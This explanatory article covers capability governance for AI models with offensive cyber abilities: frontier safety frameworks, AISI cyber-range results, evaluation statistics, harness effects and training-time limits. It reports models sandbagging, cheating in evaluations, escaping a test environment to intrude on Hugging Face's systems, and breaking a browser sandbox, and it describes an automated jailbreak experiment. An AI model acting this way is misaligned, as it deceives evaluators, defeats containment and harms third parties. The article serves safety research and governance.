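# Capability governance for AI systems with offensive cyber abilities, and its relation to sandboxing and access controls

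## What capability governance is, and the controls it is compared with

Capability governance means measuring what an AI model can do and using the results to decide which abilities it may keep, which of those its users may use, and what protection each requires. In computer security, the relevant abilities are those that help someone attack a system, such as finding flaws in software, writing code that exploits them, or moving through a network after breaking in. AI developers practise capability governance mainly through published policies that commit them to testing new models and to adding safeguards, or stopping, once a model reaches a stated level of ability. It works alongside three other controls: access control, which determines who may use a model; deployment filters, which block particular requests and answers; and sandboxes, which limit what a running model can reach or change.

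### Models, agents and software flaws

A large language model is a program that produces text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model or change its behaviour by training it further. Most leading developers therefore keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests to the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so other people can run and alter the model without the developer's oversight.

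A model on its own takes in text and produces text. To act on a computer, it needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a procedure for trying something, checking the result and trying again. The model and harness together are called an agent.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software's owner did not intend, such as read another customer's files. An exploit is the code or input that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the people who could fix it, so no fix exists when an attacker first uses it. A good part of an agent's skill at finding vulnerabilities can come from its harness. In *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) give the example of Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which joins a language model to tools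 such as a code browser and a debugger. They describe it as the first language-model agent to discover a zero-day.

Attackers and defenders both look for vulnerabilities, and they do the same work until they find one. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, treats this dual use as a basic difficulty because anyone who can identify a weakness can exploit it or patch it. Defenders also need to know how to write exploits, although that skill seems more specific to attackers. Companies have long paid penetration testers to break into their systems, because an attack that works shows which weaknesses matter in practice.

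Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) take this point furthest, with an economic argument, in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. A tailored exploit has traditionally taken so much expert labour that attackers saved it for valuable targets and used generic automated tools on everyone else. An agent can probe thousands of obscure systems at almost no extra cost, so an attacker who seldom succeeds can still make a profit. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders need attacking agents of their own to predict which flaws an adversary would exploit at that scale. They would confine those agents to audited cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks) and pass the findings to agents built only for defence. Their argument is a good reason not to remove attack skill from every model, but it doesn't justify giving that skill to everybody, which they do not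 propose.

### A term without a settled meaning

Researchers use the phrase "capability governance" for different things. In *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, Sidik and Rokach (2026) use it for control over which tools an agent may invoke. They found that OpenClaw, a popular program for running agents, gave an agent fifteen tools, including one that executes arbitrary commands, when it needed only one to summarise a document. They built a system that hides the unneeded tools. Their work does not cover dangerous advice that a model gives in plain text, though a developer testing for cyber risk wants to know whether the model could give it. In *Beyond Compute*, Watson (2025) applies the phrase to regulation and proposes scoring AI systems on thirteen weighted factors, with training compute counting for 7 per cent of the total and autonomy for 11, whereas existing rules are based mostly on computing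 power. The word "capability" also varies in meaning, and in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) it covers the actions an agent can carry out with its tools and resources, such as running code or searching the internet.

The nearest established concept is model-level governance, Goemans and colleagues' term for measures based on a model's capability profile. Their examples include tests for dangerous abilities, protection of the weights, and unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model after training. Capability governance of cyber-capable models is roughly the cyber branch of model-level governance, and its central decision is whether to release, restrict or withhold a model.

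Several other terms overlap with capability governance. A frontier AI framework, also known as a frontier safety policy, is a document in which a developer explains how it will manage severe risks from its most advanced models. Most such documents contain capability thresholds, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines as predefined abilities at which additional safety measures become necessary. Developers base thresholds on capability because, as the Frontier Model Forum explains, risk thresholds require estimates of future harm that nobody can make reliably, and training compute is easy to check but tracks danger poorly. Differential access means giving defenders earlier or fuller use of a cyber-capable model than others get. Staged release means giving a model first to a small, closely monitored group of users and expanding access as the safeguards prove effective.

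Capability governance is distinct from capability-based security, an older idea in computing in which a capability is a token that a program must hold before it can open a file or call a tool. *AgentCap* (2026) applies the older idea to AI agents, with a signed, short-lived token for each approved tool call. "Capability" there refers to what an agent is permitted to do, whereas in capability governance it means what a model is able to do, with or without permission.

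### Four questions about one model

The table sets capability governance beside the three controls that people most often confuse with it.

| Control | Question | Object controlled | When it acts | Who operates it | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability governance | What can the model do, and what follows? | The model's abilities, and decisions to train, use or release it | At tests during training, before release and afterwards | The developer's safety staff and leadership, at times with outside testers or a government | Ability that the tests did not bring out, or that a better harness adds later |
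| Access control | Who may use it? | Accounts, model versions, copies of the weights | When someone applies, logs in or tries to reach the weights | The developer or a cloud provider | What an approved user does next; copies already in other hands |
| Deployment filter | Which requests and answers pass? | Requests, answers and conversations | While the model is in use | The developer, or a company that builds on the model | The purpose behind an innocent-looking request |
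| Sandbox | What can the running system touch? | Files, processes and network connections | Whenever the agent runs code or uses a tool | Whoever runs the agent: developer, tester or customer | Flaws in the sandbox itself; the later use of results that leave it |

Refusals are deployment filters, even though developers train them into a model's weights. The Frontier Model Forum notes that safety training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying ability in place, and a jailbreak (an input that defeats the safeguards) or a little retraining can bring it out again. Unlearning targets the ability itself, so it belongs to capability governance, although the Forum described such methods as largely experimental and not in wide use against cyber risks. The Forum also classifies a model's interaction with external systems as access control. It makes sense to separate that interaction from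 control over who can use the model, because a user's trustworthiness doesn't determine how well the agent's environment is isolated.

Developers can do more about some entries in the last column of the table than others. For capability tests, Goemans and colleagues identify three ways in which ability can grow without any change to the model: more computing power at the time of use, a better harness, and restricted assets, such as a government's store of undisclosed vulnerabilities. Developers can try to anticipate the first two by testing with generous budgets and good tools, but they can hardly test with restricted assets they do not have. Goemans and colleagues observe that developers increasingly ask what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than what the model's maximum ability is. That question is easier to answer, but the answer depends on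 how accurate the developer's assumptions about the attacker are.

Access controls, like any system of credentials, can let in the wrong people. The Frontier Model Forum mentions fabricated credentials, changed affiliations and insiders at legitimate organisations. Open-weight models pose a more basic problem, because there is no account to refuse. Filters can miss a harmful job when an attacker divides it into harmless-looking steps or spreads it over several accounts. A sandbox is itself software, so a model that is good at finding software flaws may be able to escape it. After a July 2026 security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

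### How measured ability sets the strength of the other controls

Of the four questions, the one about capability comes first. A developer needs some view of what the model could do if its protections failed before it can sensibly choose how strictly to vet users, how much to filter or how strong to make a sandbox. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explicitly ties safeguards to capability. A model at the level OpenAI calls High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

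The rule had large consequences in the summer of 2026, as OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes. After preliminary evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI required its strictest isolation for all work with Astra and for other cyber-related work. It already required monitoring of training and tests that involved tools. On 7 August, when it judged that Astra might have critical ability, it extended this requirement to every use of Astra with tools. A significant number of Astra workloads stopped until engineers had moved them to the new environments. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

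Suspicion was enough to trigger these measures, because waiting for a firm result would have meant running the decisive tests under protection designed for a weaker model. OpenAI had taken a similar approach in December 2025. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reported that scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, had risen from 27 per cent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 per cent for a successor in November. OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could reach High.

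Capability testing also depends on sandboxing. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers often run cyber tests before applying any safeguards, to measure the model's maximum ability, and again afterwards. The first tests deliberately run without filters, so the sandbox has to provide much of the protection that filters otherwise would. OpenAI says it relies on sandboxing and monitoring in the research stage because that is when it knows least about whether the model will behave as intended. Once a model is released to employees and then to customers, it needs wider access to be useful, and the company relies more on the model's training and on controls in the product around it.

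### One request from three senders

Suppose a developer finds that a model can discover and exploit unknown flaws in ordinary business software. The developer decides to offer a heavily filtered version to the public and a less filtered one to defenders whose identity it has checked. It then receives the same request three times, "Find the flaws in this codebase."

The first time, the request comes from the person who maintains the code. The main control here is access control, which gives the maintainer a version with fewer restrictions because they have shown who they are and which project they look after. The filter allows the search for flaws, and may allow a small exploit that proves a flaw is real, but still blocks a request for ransomware. The agent works in a sandbox on a copy of the code, so a faulty exploit cannot damage the live service. The list of flaws then has to leave the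 sandbox so that someone can fix them. If a criminal has stolen the maintainer's account, every control operates in the same way and the criminal gets the list.

An anonymous user sends the same words. The codebase may be a student's homework or the software of a hospital that the user hopes to extort, and the request alone is not enough to determine which. Without an identity to check, access control can only assign the public version, so preventing misuse depends mainly on the filter. The Frontier Model Forum advises looking at context, such as the type of target and whether the help would remove a real bottleneck for an attacker. A cautious filter might let the model explain a weakness and how to fix it but stop it from producing a working exploit. This will inconvenience some maintainers who never applied for vetted access. The sandbox adds little protection for third parties, because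 the user may be running the agent on their own machine and can set the sandbox's limits.

In the third case, the request comes from the developer's own test harness and goes to an agent running a new model whose ability nobody yet knows. The testers have switched the filters off because a refusal would hide the skill they want to measure. Access control still matters, because few employees should be able to start such a test or copy the weights, but it does not constrain what the agent does during the test. Only the sandbox and any monitoring around it can do that. The test result determines which version the maintainer and the anonymous user will get next.

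### Developer frameworks from 2023 to 2026

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that it introduced the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023. Anthropic was the first developer to publish one. Its original version is dated 19 September 2023 in the change log of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). OpenAI followed on 18 December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. This version already limited deployment and development by level of risk, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, its entry in the AGORA policy database. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and four more joined later.

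By December 2025 twelve companies had such policies, and METR compared them. All twelve included safeguards for deployment, and eleven included security for model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight stated conditions for halting development. Only seven committed the company to tests that bring out a model's full capabilities, the least common of the elements METR counted. This gap matters because a model can cross a threshold undetected if the test underestimates its capabilities.

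The policies had begun to converge on cyber risk. In early 2026, the Frontier Model Forum found two recurring thresholds among its members: a model that significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a system that conducts an attack from start to finish without human help. The Forum conceded that developers still had to judge for themselves what "significantly" means.

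Meanwhile lawmakers were turning the voluntary documents into obligations. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that includes thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to set measurable risk tiers defined by what models can do. In May 2026 OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet both sets of rules, and kept its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, with provisions for risk reports and external review. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gave a mixed assessment of the move to version 3. It argued that being honest about constraints was better than keeping promises the company would not follow in practice, but that other developers might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own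 commitments. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would also change its Preparedness Framework, to bring the new safeguards for training and deployment together.

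## Measuring what a model can do in a cyberattack

Cyber testers have to link a harm that may never have happened to something they can observe on a computer. A developer first describes who would attack, how the model would help them, and how much damage would follow. It then names an ability that such an attack would need, picks tasks that require it, runs the model on them, and decides from the results whether the model has reached a capability threshold. A mistake at any step can affect this decision by making the model look weaker or stronger than it is.

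### From threat to threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks cyber ability because it believes this ability could plausibly lead to such harm, in ways that attackers could not have achieved at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021.

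A model reaches High, the lower of OpenAI's two levels, if it removes obstacles that now keep attackers from working at a larger scale. It could do this by running whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets automatically, or by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that are useful in real attacks. A model reaches Critical if, with tools but no human help, it can find zero-days of every severity and write working exploits for them in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It also reaches Critical if, told only the broad aim, it can plan a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

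Either alternative is enough, so a model could reach Critical by repeatedly producing zero-day exploits without ever conducting a whole attack. High mostly covers work that attackers already do, at much greater volume, while Critical covers threats with no clear precedent. OpenAI gives no figure for "many" and no test for "hardened", so people have to judge whether results fit these terms. OpenAI also warns that, at the High level, a model that could act alone for long periods and get past sandboxing or monitoring might leave the company unable to track its other risks.

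The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set a cyber threshold that a model reaches when it gives attackers enough extra help with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale. Anthropic's policy, in its 2025 versions, had no formal cyber threshold and listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate further. A proper test of Google DeepMind's threshold would compare what attackers achieve with and without the model. Testers can check OpenAI's wording by running the model alone, which is cheaper but leaves out what a skilled person and a model could do together.

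OpenAI's testers try to use the model as a capable attacker would, with its strongest settings, a version that hardly ever refuses, and the best harness available. If the company plans to publish the weights, the testers should also try retraining the model. They run automated tests first, each with a score, fixed in advance, that indicates the model may have crossed the threshold. The scores go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deeper investigation, such as an attack exercise by human experts or a study by outside testers. The group also weighs how sound the tests were, so no score automatically makes a model Critical.

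### Flags, exploits and simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked their cyber abilities since 2023. It began with questions in a chat window, then moved to capture-the-flag challenges and later to simulated networks, because the earlier tests became too easy. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

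Capture-the-flag tasks suit automated testing because a program can check whether the solver found the hidden text. Testers can run hundreds of them and compare models over the years. But each task isolates a particular skill, and the solver knows from the start that there is a weakness to find. Real attackers may spend days on a system that has no usable flaw, and they have to combine many steps across several machines.

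Exploit-writing benchmarks start later in the process, with a known vulnerability. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn such vulnerabilities into working exploits, and SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's Astra achieved a perfect score. The benchmark does not test whether a model can find the flaw, reach a machine that has it, or carry out the rest of the attack after getting in. Older vulnerabilities are also a problem because the model may have been trained on published exploits for them. OpenAI also tested Astra on more recently disclosed flaws, and during that test the model found two zero-days on its own. In other work, it broke out of a browser's sandbox to run commands on the underlying machine, and it chained several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full administrative control. These results are more useful than the perfect score for judging Astra against the Critical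 definition, because a benchmark cannot measure ability beyond its maximum score.

A cyber range tests whether a model can combine the steps of an attack. AISI describes its ranges as networks of machines, services and vulnerabilities that experts arrange into an attack chain. The chain starts after the attacker has gained access to the network. Until late 2026, AISI's ranges had no active defenders and little of the defensive software that a well-protected company would run. They also did not penalize models for setting off alarms, so they did not measure stealth.

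Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, has tried to fill some of these gaps. One of its test suites, FrontierCyber, uses real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any at the highest level, Elite. Another suite contains 22 short tasks, some of them on evading detection, and Astra solved 20 at least once. Counting a single success is generous, and it suits attacks that can be retried better than those in which the first failure alerts the target.

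### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI's first widely reported range was The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimated that human experts would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Testers had told Mythos Preview to attack and had given it access to the network. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended business networks by itself, but said it could not tell whether the model could also succeed against well-defended ones.

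Mythos Preview failed at a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates a site with industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial machinery.

A second developer caught up within weeks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, according to results AISI published on 30 April. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites this as evidence that attack skill may be a by-product of general progress in reasoning, coding and autonomy. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes later tests in which GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved later in its training) completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. A developer that tests each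 named model only once could miss improvements between checkpoints.

In December 2026 AISI reported on Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* says AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. AISI planned no route through the range, which has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and a dedicated computer for the most powerful administrator accounts.

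The models began on a machine with a network connection and no login for the company's systems. They received no guidance beyond their goal, which was to recover the scrambled form of the chief administrator's password for the research section. This would give them control of that section's Windows computers. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault ended its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

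The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. Automated protection ran on the simulated company's computers, but no person or AI system watched for intruders or responded to them. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that helps protect stored credentials, because it worked badly inside the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, without cloud services, real users or the many old systems that most companies have.

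AISI also misconfigured a router, which let the models pass off their connections as internal and reach protected services without first breaking into the machines on the outside. This weakens any claim that Astra can get into a hardened company from the internet. It matters less for the comparison with The Last Ones, where the attacker also starts with network access. Mathur reports that AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

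According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. It also provided no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Haigh nonetheless thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks by themselves, as Help Net Security reports. That seems fair, since Zero Energy had no defenders on duty and many real companies have none at night either.

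### What ten attempts can show

Ten attempts leave a lot of room for luck. Suppose a model has the same probability *p* of success each time, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^10. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest success rate that ten failures do not exclude at the 95 per cent level, on a one-sided test:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

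A model that fails all ten test attempts may still succeed about one time in four, and an attacker can try again. At a success rate of 26 per cent, the chance of at least one success in five independent tries is 1 − 0.74^5, or about 78 per cent. At 30 per cent, it is about 83 per cent.

This arithmetic assumes that attempts are independent. But a model that fails because it lacks a particular skill will probably fail again on the same network, and a failed attack on a live company may alert its staff. The arithmetic fits best when an attacker tries many unrelated targets and does not care which one is breached, the kind of attack that Zhuo and colleagues expect cheap agents to make profitable.

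The table shows a range of plausible success rates for each of AISI's results. The same calculation gives both ends of each range, and each end is a one-sided 95 per cent bound.

| Range and model | Successes | Plausible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 9% to 61% |
| The Last Ones, GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 4% to 51% |
| The Last Ones, newer Mythos Preview checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 30% to 85% |
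| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 76% to 100% |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 78% to 100% |

The difference between 3 successes and 2 is too small to rank Mythos Preview above GPT-5.5. The rise from 3 to 6 between the two Mythos Preview checkpoints is also weak evidence of improvement, because two equally able models would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower, where the older one had failed, makes a real improvement more likely. For the two Astra models on Zero Energy, even the low end of the range is above three quarters.

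More attempts would narrow the ranges. A model would have to fail 299 times in a row to bring the upper bound down to 1 per cent. At $168 a run, this would cost about $50,000, which is little to a company that trains frontier models. But the bound would hold only for the same task, harness, time limit and computing budget. The model might succeed with a better harness or a larger budget, and no number of runs under the old conditions would show this.

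### Why developers say they "cannot rule out" a level

Testers call their effort to bring out everything a model can do elicitation, and they could nearly always have tried more. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. AISI takes a similar view of Zero Energy. Its testers believe the Astra models can probably do more than they observed, according to Engadget.

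Testers sometimes limit a model on purpose, as AISI does when it estimates cyber "time horizons". A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model can complete with a given reliability. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend. To keep results comparable, AISI allows each model only 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and uses a simple harness. On the ranges it allows up to 100 million tokens, and the models were still improving at that limit.

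AISI acknowledges that the cap leads it to understate what models can do. Without the cap, the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon, because the longest task in the set takes a human only 12 hours. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the cap. The figures are useful for judging how fast ability is growing, but they are much too low as an estimate of what a well-funded attacker could get from a model.

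Models might also hold back in a test and perform worse than they would under real conditions, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI lists this as a threat to its evaluations. Its answer is to find an elicitation method that overcomes the problem, or else to assume a cautious upper estimate of what the model could have scored.

A success is stronger evidence than a failure, because one genuine zero-day exploit shows that a model can write one, whereas a hundred failures may only show that the testers used a poor harness. Developers therefore ask whether the evidence rules out a capability level, rather than waiting for proof that the model has reached it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, said that early results and expert assessments meant the company could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. By 1 September, after further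 tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* stated that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of the company's models to do so.

The lower-bound argument assumes that the model succeeded without cheating, which its users don't always mention. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a score that includes cheating can be too high. The bound also applies only to settings like the one tested. A model that succeeds in a network without defenders might do worse against a company whose staff are watching. During one test in July 2026, models escaped the test environment and intruded on Hugging Face's systems, which gave developers a kind of evidence that benchmark scores don't provide.

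### Whether the model or the harness has the ability

Riegler and colleagues ask whether these tests give the model credit for work that the software around it does. They wrote a program of about 550 lines and planted nine vulnerabilities in it, each of a different type. They also added harmless code that looks dangerous, to fool simple scanners. They then tested an open-weight model on the program. The model had only 1.2 billion weights, small enough for the whole experiment to run on an ordinary laptop in about four minutes.

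The full system worked in two phases. First, several copies of the model, each with its own role, read the source code with help from a scanner that searches for suspicious text patterns. The system then ran the program on many unusual inputs, a method called fuzzing, while a tool checked for memory errors. The researchers had written the starting inputs by hand. The system found all 9 vulnerabilities.

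The researchers then removed the handmade inputs, the pattern scanner, and a component that tidied up the model's labels. They counted a flaw as found only if the model's own input crashed the program or the model pointed to the correct line of code. The model found none of the nine flaws by causing a crash. It pointed to the correct line for two of them, and named the type of flaw correctly for only one of those two. Many of its test inputs were unusable because they contained truncated commands or placeholder text. In the full system, the handmade inputs and the pattern scanner had accounted for seven of the nine finds, and the one find credited to the model's own reading duplicated one that another component had already made.

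Riegler and colleagues present the perfect score as a measure of their own system only. They had revised the harness through five versions against these same nine flaws, and an early version reached a false 100 per cent by reading the answers from comments in the code. They rely instead on the difference between scores of 9 and 0 with the same model and program. The experiment shows how badly one combined score can mislead. It cannot show that a good harness makes up for a weak model on real software. The researchers never varied the size of the model, so they do not claim that harnesses matter more than models.

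AgentFlow, a system by Liu and colleagues (2026) that searches for good harnesses automatically, provides better evidence that harnesses matter at scale. It writes each harness as a small program, runs it, and uses data on what the agents did and which parts of the target they reached to propose changes. Liu and colleagues ran the search against a widely used web browser for seven days, using an open-weight model and 192 graphics processors. It found ten zero-days, all confirmed by the browser's maker, including two critical flaws that let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox. Riegler and colleagues report that, with the model held fixed, success rates on a set of 89 command-line tasks ranged from 20 to 80 per cent across publicly ranked harnesses.

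That experiment should worry a developer more than the one with the planted flaws. The targets were real, somebody outside the project confirmed the finds, and an attacker running the same model would have had no account for a company to close. AISI's results on Zero Energy, however, suggest that as models improve, they may take over part of what a handmade harness used to supply. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while both Astra models succeeded in every finished run and built many of the tools they needed during the runs. In either case, a developer has to test with a good harness and should describe it when reporting the score. Riegler and colleagues likewise want developers to publish results as lower bounds, together with the test conditions, and evaluators to report separately what the model contributed.

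### When a refusal counts as a success

The other experiment by Riegler and colleagues tested safeguards. The usual score in such tests can exaggerate the danger. Five copies of the same small model worked together to jailbreak two larger ones, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They shared a memory of attacks that had worked, and over 15 rounds they combined and altered the best ones. Each target received 225 attacks asking for instructions for explosives, a phishing email or help breaking into a computer.

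Language models graded the answers, as is common in such tests, with GPT-4o grading Claude's and Claude grading GPT-4o's. By these grades, the attacks succeeded 60.9 per cent of the time against GPT-4o and 40 per cent against Claude. One of the researchers then read every answer counted as a success and looked for concrete steps that someone could follow to cause harm. The researcher found such steps in 103 answers from GPT-4o, or 45.8 per cent of the attacks on it, and in none from Claude. GPT-4o had often graded Claude's neatly organised refusals as compliance.

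A buyer who rejected every model with a jailbreak rate above 30 per cent would have rejected both and missed the difference between them. The attackers also appeared to improve against Claude, as their success rate rose from 6.7 per cent in the early rounds to 46.7 per cent later, but they never got an answer that was harmful by the stricter standard.

The gap between GPT-4o and Claude is more reliable than the exact figures, because a single person judged each answer once and kept no record of the individual decisions. Three automated graders using a published scoring guide also found a much higher rate of harmful answers from GPT-4o, but their estimates of Claude's rate ranged from 1.9 to 11.6 per cent. Newer models had replaced both by the middle of 2026, and only one of the three requests was for help with hacking. The lesson for cyber governance is fairly narrow. A jailbreak rate measures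 how often a filter seems to fail, so someone still has to check what the attacker obtained.

### Does this undermine restrictions on models?

Riegler and colleagues conclude that restricting access to a model is necessary but not sufficient, and that whoever builds a harness should have to assess it, a role that current law does not clearly cover. They accept the objection that restrictions give defenders time, but think that time is short, because a second developer's model matched Mythos Preview on AISI's range within weeks. They also point out that the US government lifted its June 2026 restrictions on two Anthropic models in under three weeks. That is a weak argument, since officials lifted the restrictions after testing the safeguards, and we can't infer from their decision how far the ability had spread. The NCSC's estimate is more useful. According to Help Net Security, the NCSC puts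 open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind the leading ones and expects open models to match Astra's cyber ability during 2027. A few months is enough to fix many vulnerabilities if defenders have the stronger model first.

Another objection is that building an effective harness takes expertise, so withholding the best models still stops the ordinary attacker. The researchers accept that their own harness took months of skilled work, but reply that policy is aimed at states and organised criminals, who already have the skill, and that anyone can use a harness once it has been published. The second point is persuasive, but the first overlooks attackers with little expertise. These are the people a restriction on models would hold back, and the Frontier Model Forum's members have a separate threshold for them.

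Riegler and colleagues concede that one planted program proves little about software in general, and they propose to test their system next on real vulnerabilities, in versions of the software that predate the fix. They also concede that attackers will ignore any duty to assess a harness, but they intend that duty for evaluators, companies and buyers who rely on capability figures. The most awkward objection follows from their own argument. If no developer can be sure what others will get out of a model, keeping it away from most people is a sensible precaution. They acknowledge that they do not rebut this objection.

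### Arguing that a model lacks an ability

A developer may still want to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous. It can do so in a safety case, which is a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. In November 2024, AISI published a template for the part of a safety case that argues the model lacks dangerous offensive cyber abilities. The template divides this claim into smaller ones. The developer identifies the ways the model could cause harm, derives a set of proxy tasks from each to stand in for the real attack, specifies how to run the tasks, and connects the results to the main claim.

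One possible threat is that an amateur uses a model to shut down a hospital's network. The model would have to move between machines and gain administrator rights. Testers give it that task in a simulated hospital with no defenders, and provide it with a strong harness and a large budget. If it fails there, it will presumably also fail in a real hospital, where conditions are harder. The lack of defenders makes a success in a cyber range hard to interpret, but it makes a failure stronger evidence that the model could not carry out the real attack.

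A model that fails a proxy task may still be able to carry out the real attack. The attack may have a route that does not require the ability the task tests, someone may soon build a better harness, or ten failures may have been bad luck. A careful developer would choose tasks somewhat easier than the real attack, run them many times, and repeat them when elicitation methods improve. It would also set its alarm threshold below the capability level it considers dangerous, because a model that nearly passes today may pass with next year's tools.

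A developer can make an inability argument only while the model keeps failing the tests. OpenAI can no longer make one for Astra at the Critical level. A developer in that position has to rely on safeguards and containment, or try to train the model so that it lacks the ability.

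## Limiting cyber capability during training

When a developer can no longer argue that its model is too weak to be dangerous, it can try to limit what the next version is able to do. It can leave attack material out of the training data, train a finished model to unlearn specific knowledge, or leave attack tasks out of reinforcement learning. These methods differ from refusal training, which leaves the skill in place. The developer can also keep a strong model to itself and use it to build a narrower one for defenders.

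The ideal test of any of these methods would use two models that differ only in whether the method was applied. Testers would compare them on attack tasks and ordinary programming, with refusals switched off, and then measure how much further training it takes to restore the attack ability. The evidence from 2026 falls well short of this because developers have mostly compared their models with other models that differ in many ways.

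### Leaving attack material out of the data

A model first learns language and code by predicting the next piece of text across trillions of tokens. Before this stage, a developer can filter out malware, leaked passwords and collections of exploits. Developers hope the model will then learn how computers work without learning specific ways to attack them. Zhuo and colleagues note that some developers also remove examples of vulnerable code. However, a model presumably needs to see some insecure code to learn how to recognise and repair it.

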